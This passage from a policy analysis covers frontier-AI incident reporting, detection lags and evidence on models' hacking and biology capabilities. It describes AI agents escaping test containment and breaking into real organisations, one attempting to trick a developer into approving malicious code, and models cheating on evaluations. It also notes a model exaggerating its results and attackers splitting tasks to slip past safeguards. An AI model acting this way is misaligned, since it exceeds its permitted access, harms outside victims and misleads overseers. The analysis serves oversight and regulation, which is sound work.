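
| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
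| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores for analysing risks matter most when comparing reports. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so two companies could each report that a new model adds little risk because the other already sells something similar, even as total risk grows.

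These scores measure how specific a company's written promises are, but a company may do more or less than it promises. The standard comes from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also an author of this study. Someone who thought nuclear power was a poor model for AI would weight the criteria differently. But the study also finds that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and that finding doesn't depend on the exact weights.

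### How a regulator could pool reports

To make reports comparable, a regulator could first replace the companies' categories, such as "High" or "CB-1", with common definitions. It would ask whether a model can do something specific, for example break into a particular test network without safeguards using no more than 50 million tokens.

A standard form would record the score along with the model version, tools, token limit, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. It should also list the dangerous capabilities the developer did not test for, so that readers don't mistake an untested capability for one that was tested for and not found.

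For incidents, the regulator could start from the OECD's common reporting framework. The EU wants its incident monitoring to match this framework where possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The EU's draft guidance on incident reporting covers only systems the AI Act calls high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The law firm Latham & Watkins suggests that companies with duties under the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models use the guidance as a reference for the models too.

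Each developer would also run a small set of baseline tests. Suppose company A puts a warning label on any model that scores above 50% on a shared hacking test, and company B does so only above 70%. A model that scores 60% would get a label at A but not at B. The regulator could compare the scores directly and use them to work out roughly what each company's label means. It would need to replace the questions regularly, because developers would see them.

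The state laws already provide some of what is needed to pool information across developers. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries. New York's office can consider adding reporting requirements, so it could introduce a standard form. It can also pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government, but doesn't mention sharing internal-use summaries. New York is therefore in the best position to combine information about unreleased models.

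The regulator could then publish a summary without company names. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce one every year from 1 January 2027, covering the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This report does not have to include anything from the internal-use summaries, so it may leave out what developers found in testing. New York and Illinois require their reports to include any other information the state considers relevant to frontier model safety, which could cover test results.

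### Working out a competitor's figures

Leaving out names does little to protect companies when only a few of them report. Suppose a yearly summary counts seven incidents, and only companies A and B reported any. Company A reported five, so it knows that B reported two.

If there is a third company, C, then company A knows only that B and C reported two incidents between them. But if C tells its customers that it had no incidents, A can conclude that B reported both. If A had reported all seven itself, it would know immediately that its competitors had reported none.

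The more statistics a regulator publishes, the more a company can infer about its competitors' scores. Suppose three companies run the same baseline test, and the regulator publishes an average score of 60% and a lowest score of 40%. Company A scored 75%, so the other two scores must add up to 105%. One of them is 40%, so the other is 65%. Company A doesn't know which competitor got which score, but it might be able to work that out from public benchmarks.

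New York and Illinois will make this slightly easier, since each must publish a list of the large developers registered with it. A company can use the lists to see which competitors could have contributed to a total.

A regulator could publish ranges instead. If the summary said "five to nine incidents", company A could conclude only that B had reported no more than four. But the public would not notice a rise from five to nine. Combining several years or waiting for more companies to report would also protect the companies, but it would delay warnings. Regulators could avoid much of this trade-off by confidentially exchanging reports that name the companies and publishing only ranges.

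A competitor may learn nothing useful from an incident count, since it contains little information about how a model works. The bigger risk is that companies will report less if they expect competitors to use the figures against them.

### Incentives to look less

A developer that doesn't test for a dangerous capability has nothing to report about it. Suppose one company tests for ten capabilities and reports finding two, while another tests for one and reports finding none. A regulator that decided whom to audit by counting reported capabilities would choose the first company, although the second may be more dangerous. Most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so many companies have promised little testing for unfamiliar dangers.

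The state laws may also encourage developers to make vague promises, because they penalise a large developer for not following its own framework, and one that commits to little has less to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. New York's law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may help, but it doesn't prescribe the tests.

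**Penalties.** California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. Large developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of it. If California had a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. A company would probably worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

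Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents too, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large ones.

Companies may also not report incidents because they fear that a report will be used against them. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

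**Whistleblowers.** Employees are among the few people who can tell a regulator about tests that a company ran but didn't report. California bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them anyway.

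California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous capability while working on something else must rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and having a dangerous model isn't illegal. Illinois copies California's definition of covered employees but also protects reports to its emergency management agency. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's whistleblower protections with New York's registration scheme.

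**Spot checks.** A regulator could repeat a random sample of the reported tests. Suppose a developer reports 20 results, 3 of them false. If the regulator repeats 5 tests, it has a 60% chance of checking at least one false result, and if it repeats 10, the chance is 89%. The regulator could also require a complete list of the tests run on each model. This would make it harder to leave out bad results, because employees could contradict the list if it was wrong.

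Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the company has complied with its framework and transparency duties, but doesn't have to test any model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* nevertheless describes the audits as safety audits of frontier models. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the company sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

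California passed two laws in 2026 to set up a framework for independent audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state's November recommendations would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature adopts them, the state would no longer have to rely on the tests developers choose.

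### What had become public by December 2026

No incident report or penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026. Developers may have filed reports that aren't public, because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The first yearly summary from the California Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, according to the register entry for its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The entry lists no summary as filed.

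The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. In the EU, the AI Office's August letters concerned training-data summaries, which reveal little about what a model can do.

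## Incidents and misuse observed in the world

Several serious incidents became known in 2026 without a public report under these laws. In one case the victim noticed the attack, developers found other incidents by searching old test records, and a newspaper reported one that the company involved had decided not to announce.

### What one incident proves

An incident proves that a model did something at least once, under particular conditions. This gives a lower bound on its capability, because a model that has broken into a company's servers can do so, whatever it scored on tests. But incidents also depend on the model's propensity and on how well its developer contained it, so a regulator has to separate these factors from capability before comparing developers.

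In two cases from 2026, AI models broke into real organisations during testing, but they reached the internet in different ways. In July, OpenAI agents that should have had no internet access got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and at least one reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorised. In the other case, Claude models broke into three organisations during hacking tests, the first in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

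The OpenAI case is strong evidence of hacking skill and of a tendency to overstep. The Anthropic case is mainly evidence of poor containment, since weaker models could probably have done the same. It also offers a little evidence about propensity. Claude Opus 4.7 realised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but this never led it to stop, whereas a newer internal model stopped once it realised the same. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

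Both companies had turned off some of the safeguards that apply to customers, so neither case shows what a criminal with an ordinary account could do. In the OpenAI case, the agents improvised a message board to share discoveries, and OpenAI thinks this let them achieve far more than any one of them could have alone. Common tests that run one agent at a time would miss this, so they could understate the danger.

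A regulator learns very little from the absence of known incidents involving a model. Suppose a model that can carry out a serious attack has a 30% chance of causing one within a year. If there is a 50% chance that somebody traces the attack to the model, and a 50% chance that whoever does so makes it public, the chance of a public incident is 7.5%. Even if models without the capability never cause such an incident, a year without a public incident lowers the odds that a model has the capability by only 7.5%.

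### How long detection took

| Event in 2026 | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the authorities or the public knew | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic, searching its test records | 24 July | Public on 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Gemini breaks into three companies, May | Apparently Irregular, the firm that ran the tests | By late July | Public on 18 September, authorities on an unclear date | 110 to 140 |
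| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | OpenAI, searching its records | By 12 August | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September | 97 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–12 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Public on 16 July, but without OpenAI's name until 21 July | 5, or 10 with the name |

The Hugging Face intrusion had the shortest lag and was the only case in which the victim noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday activity, flagged the intrusion. The company told law enforcement and published an account within days, but it did not know which model was responsible. The main attacker was a model that OpenAI had never released, whereas Hugging Face thought the attacker had used either a commercial model with its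 safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were involved. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because of it (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

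**Medicare.** Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the breach by about 54 days later, and took another 29 days to tell the agency. The total is 83 days by Australian dates, or 84 counting from 18 June, the US date of the breach.

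OpenAI sent its warning about the breach to a public tip inbox, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia had not detected the breach on its own, and the prime minister said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

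Ordinary data-breach laws would be of limited help in a case like this. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak, according to CNA. But the agent copied aggregate health statistics and internal files, and the Australian government believes the agent did not reach any personal data.

Anthropic began searching for incidents involving Claude on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and found all three by the next day. Almost all of the delay of about three months therefore passed before anyone looked. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so a regulator can't count on victims to report such incidents.

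In late July, Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem with its tests, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed Gemini's breaches only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Google said it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. It also said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

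Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular was also running the tests in which models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations, so these incidents are not independent evidence that each company contains its models badly. A regulator that had learned of one incident could have asked Irregular which other companies it had tested for. At the end of August, the EU's AI Office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they respond when models get out of a test environment (Wright, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). By then Google had known about Gemini's breaches for about a month, but the public did not hear of them until three weeks later.

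These lags probably make detection look quicker than it is, because they include only the events that somebody eventually found.

### Searching records and watching networks

Much of the lag passed before anyone looked, so a regulator could shorten it by requiring developers to search their test records regularly. Developers would need software for this because the relevant runs can be rare. Of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, six were involved in the breaches. Someone who read a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

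A developer can improve these odds by starting with the tasks that models keep failing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, which includes some tasks no model can complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By starting with them, reviewers would have checked about a fifth of the benchmark and covered nearly all the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI found this pattern afterwards, but it could have used the scores to list the unsolved tasks at any time.

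A search that finds no misuse is better evidence that none occurred than an absence of reports is, if the search reliably detects misuse. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Anthropic's head of safeguards told Australian MPs that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. To judge this claim, a regulator would need to know how many known intrusions the same search would catch.

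Developers can also monitor agents as they work. OpenAI told the same committee that it now does this during tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. It said this had let it notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The delay in the Medicare case was 83 days.

Between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was testing models' hacking skills, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was testing without its hacking filters, took the other two. AISI's security team noticed the activity in anonymised internet traffic leaving its network and contained it within about an hour, according to Wright. AISI published a report on 4 August.

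The 8% of AISI's runs that included unauthorised actions can't be compared with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006. The models had different tasks and different access to the internet, and AISI counted actions that did not lead to a breach.

An agent that attacks an outside computer has to send data to it, so someone monitoring traffic at the edge of the network can notice the attack without reading the model's reasoning. This method works on any model, including one that hides its intentions, but it works poorly when the traffic looks normal. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server that was allowed to download software, so a monitor that checked only which machine was connecting would not have flagged the traffic. The agent in the Medicare case was researching medical spending, so a visit to a government statistics site would have looked normal.

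A regulator can't easily watch a company's network directly, but it can ask which connections the company monitors, how quickly someone responds to an alarm, and how long the company keeps its logs.

### Criminals and spies

In the cases so far, no user set out to attack the victims. Deliberate misuse is harder to find because the people responsible try to hide it. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can see the accounts and requests, and some companies publish threat reports about the misuse they find.

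Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025. It said that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work and that people had made the main decisions. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, about two months before it published the report.

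The GTG-1002 campaign shows what skilled attackers could do by combining a released version of Claude with their own software, despite the model's safeguards. It doesn't show that a novice could have done the same. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated them, for example by claiming to have found login details that did not work. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for them to verify its account.

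Investigators have much more trouble identifying the model when they lack access to the attacker's account. In May 2026, Google said it had found the first attack it knew of in which AI had helped discover a previously unknown flaw (Semafor, *Google spots AI-assisted zero-day cyberattack*). Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find and weaponize the flaw, but did not think the model was Gemini (Gülen, 2026). A regulator could conclude from this that some available model had the capability, but could not tell which developer to audit.

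Threat reports, like reports of test results, are a poor basis for comparing developers because companies that look harder find more. A company that fears bad publicity can also publish less.

### Why use of open-weight models is hard to observe

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see the user's account or requests, so it can't ban the user or publish a threat report about them. Websites that host models can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or thousands of customers, and people can copy the files without downloading them again.

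When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, its staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Outsiders know about this legitimate use only because the company wrote about it, and an attacker using the same model in the same way would have had no reason to disclose it.

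In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese AI models. It found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Companies can download a model once, modify it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Buyers of these products may not know which model is inside, so they could answer a regulator's survey honestly and still be wrong.

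The report has a political purpose. Its foreword compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks, and its recommendations include building an American alternative. The committee therefore has a reason to emphasise how common and well hidden Chinese models are. It requested documents from three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, a maker of coding software, which is too few to measure use across the economy. But the basic difficulty does not depend on the committee's politics, and it applies equally to American open-weight models.

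Investigators sometimes identify the open-weight model used in an attack, depending on what evidence the attacker leaves behind. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Public records of misuse probably overstate the share that involves closed models. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If developers find and publish 20% of the closed-model attacks, while investigators identify the model in only 2% of the open-weight attacks, the public will hear of 20 attacks with closed models and two with open-weight ones. Attackers will seem to use closed models ten times as often, although they use both equally. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the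 real ones.

A regulator can partly make up for this by testing open-weight models more thoroughly, which it can do without the developer's permission. The committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, so the regulator should assume that somebody is already using any dangerous capability it finds.

### Incident databases

Several organisations collect incidents in public databases so that researchers can look for patterns across companies. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that draws on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies on people to submit cases, many of which also come from the news.

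An event appears in such a database only if somebody notices it, connects it to an AI model, and tells a journalist or publishes an account, and the story then attracts enough attention for the database to pick it up. Dramatic attacks on well-known companies are more likely to be recorded than a failed attempt on a small business, and incidents reported only in less widely read languages may not be recorded at all. Gemini's breaches could not have entered a database built on news reports until September, four months after they happened.

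The way a database divides events into entries also affects the count. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's breaches in a single entry, but a researcher could reasonably count them as one containment failure, three victims or six test runs. The entry is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's disclosure and the day after the company announced changes to its security. Someone who plotted entries by date might therefore mistake a peak in news coverage for a peak in incidents. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, so anyone relying on its details would need to check them against the original source.

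These databases are most useful for learning what kinds of failure have happened. If a regulator reads that a model escaped through a badly configured test environment, it can ask every developer whether its own models could do the same. Like threat reports, the databases are a poor basis for comparing developers.

### Learning from near misses

OpenAI had several near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, and an internal team saw this kind of activity at about that time. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to agents using the message board but decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led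 it to respond sooner.

The state laws would probably not have required a report in May, because nobody had been hurt. Outsiders still know little about this period. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

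The aviation industry has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the same mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

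The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to collect voluntary reports of mistakes and dangerous situations from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. NASA, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs the system and removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA can penalize people who break its rules, but it does not use the reports for enforcement, and it usually waives the penalty if someone breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

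A similar system for AI could have given other developers more than six weeks to check whether their own agents could reach the internet in the same way. It would also give a regulator many more events to learn from. Suppose one escape in 50 harms somebody outside the company. A regulator that hears only about harm will learn of the problem after 50 escapes, on average. If staff report a fifth of all escapes, it will learn after about five.

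People will report near misses only if they trust that the report won't be used against them. After the Medicare breach, an Australian government review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use protections", which restrict when the authorities can act against a company using information it volunteered. The government accepted the recommendation, but its announcement of a planned law on frontier AI did not mention the protections.

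Reporters also need to see that somebody reads and uses what they send. NASA publishes alerts and a monthly newsletter based on the reports it receives. OpenAI's warning about Medicare, by contrast, waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A reporting system for AI would need experts on call, since agents can do a lot of damage before an email reaches the right person.

Removing names from incident reports would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are so few AI companies that competitors might guess which one had reported. The organisation running the reporting system could share the technical lesson with other developers and leave out the circumstances. It could also accept reports from individual employees, who may be more willing than their employers to admit that something nearly went wrong.

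The regulator could not reliably infer the rate of dangerous events from near-miss reports. If reports doubled in a year, agents might be escaping twice as often, or staff might have become twice as willing to report it. To tell which, the regulator would need to search a random sample of test records at each company for near misses and check how many of them staff had reported.

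## Where the signals agree and conflict on hacking and biology

In 2026, most of the evidence on hacking agreed, though some of it appeared months before the rest. The evidence on biology conflicts. Models have outscored specialists on written tests since 2024, but the largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little measurable help.

### Hacking: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in the ability to find software flaws and write exploits for them. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

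AISI had early access and published its results the same month. Its main test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker already has a foothold and needs 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of this difference comes from the three complete runs. In the other seven, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, so it usually got stuck only slightly further along than Opus 4.6 did.

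In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. But the newer version also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs.

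Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. AISI's first results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use, and outsiders did not learn this until May. A regulator that tests a model before release should ask for the final version too, even if the developer gives both versions the same name.

Neither network had anyone defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview was able to attack a well-defended system. GPT-6 Astra later broke into AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The tests on undefended networks had therefore given useful early warning, although of a different company's model. Cheating can also make scores on hacking tests too high. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

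### How fast hacking ability was growing

AISI also tracks models' time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster rate.

Part of the difference comes from the periods covered. The estimate of 4.7 months starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while AISI's earlier data went back to 2023. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, also found a shorter doubling time when it measured from a later date. It estimated 9.8 months from 2019 and 5.7 months from 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers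 find*.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, at 16 minutes. Doubling every 8 months from there would have given about 28 minutes by the Mythos announcement, and doubling every 4.7 months would have given about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

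There were only six tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests were too easy to show the limits of what Mythos Preview could do. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models represent a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The estimate of 4.7 months is more robust, because leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

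AISI made that estimate in February but did not publish it until May. In the meantime, a regulator relying on published figures would still have been planning around a doubling time of 8 months.

### Why the general index looked calmer

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI progress, thought the alarm over Mythos was excessive. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's general index. He concludes that Mythos programs very well compared with earlier models, but that there is no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence.

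On Epoch AI's separate hacking index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The general and hacking results are compatible because a jump in one skill barely moves a general index. Marcus's reading is reasonable as a comment on general intelligence, but a regulator who used it to judge hacking would have missed the jump.

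Rathod (2026), a personal blog post, gives a different reading of general progress. It reports that on Anthropic's own version of the index, progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the analyst places the change. That range is too wide to settle much, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

On a rising trend, a new model can score exactly as expected and still beat every earlier one. A regulator that audited the highest-scoring models would therefore probably have chosen Mythos Preview whichever index it used. If it had relied on the general index, it would mainly have misjudged how soon to expect the danger.

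Marcus also objects that METR's time horizons require success only half the time, which is a low bar for reliability. AISI's 80% standard partly addresses this. An attacker who can keep trying may not need reliability, although early failures on a defended network might alert someone.

### What developers and defenders reported

Some security experts doubted Anthropic's account. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the affair a marketing stunt. Anthropic had an interest in the model seeming powerful, and some of its figures came from favourable conditions. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that the test imitated Firefox without some of its critical defences. The results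 are still useful for comparing the two models, but the 72% is a poor estimate of how often an attack on a real browser would succeed.

The claims about exploits held up better than the claims about finding flaws. Writing an exploit that an attacker could use takes more skill than showing that a flaw exists, and Anthropic expects the expertise needed to write one to drop significantly as similar models spread. Epoch AI agrees that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits and much better than GPT-5.5, but its evidence overlaps with AISI's because the hacking index includes AISI's tests.

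Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing claims to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many not yet disclosed individually. But the companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 average, and companies could have reached it by searching 3.6 times as hard with an older, equally productive model.

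Reports from individual users are mixed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. About 30% of the flaws the models reported in its products were false alarms, though this share fell once the company trained the model on its own systems, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said Mythos had found one minor flaw in its code. Other AI tools had already searched that code, so Mythos had less left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them more by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

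OpenAI had begun giving its models higher risk ratings before the Mythos announcement. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as "High" for hacking as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. Because Anthropic uses different categories, these ratings do not show where Mythos Preview would fall on OpenAI's scale.

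| Date | Kind of evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Incident | Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations |
| December 2025 | Common tests | AISI published its doubling time of 8 months |
| February 2026 | Developer's report | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for hacking |
| February 2026 | Common tests | AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, unpublished until May |
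| 7 April 2026 | Developer's report | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it |
| April 2026 | Common tests | Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs |
| April 2026 | General index | Mythos was near the trend, on Naam's graph |
| May 2026 | Common tests | A newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and two models exceeded both trends |
| June 2026 | Hacking index | Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend |
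| July 2026 | Incident | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Developer's report | OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" |

Training compute is missing from the table because Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for Mythos Preview. A regulator with the power to demand that figure would have known, perhaps months before April, that a large training run was under way, but not that the model would be unusually good at hacking.

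The earliest public warnings came from developers' reports, including Anthropic's November 2025 report on attacks it had detected that September. AISI confirmed the jump within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, but only because Anthropic had given it access. Outsiders without access had to wait for other people's scores, and Epoch AI's analysis of those scores appeared two months after the announcement.

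### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. Researchers at Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' filters for dangerous requests. The other half could use only the internet.

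Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

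In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a more than twofold improvement. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

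The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted higher success rates than the trial found, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial is good evidence against an effect as large as expected, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

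### AISI's results and the developers' precautions

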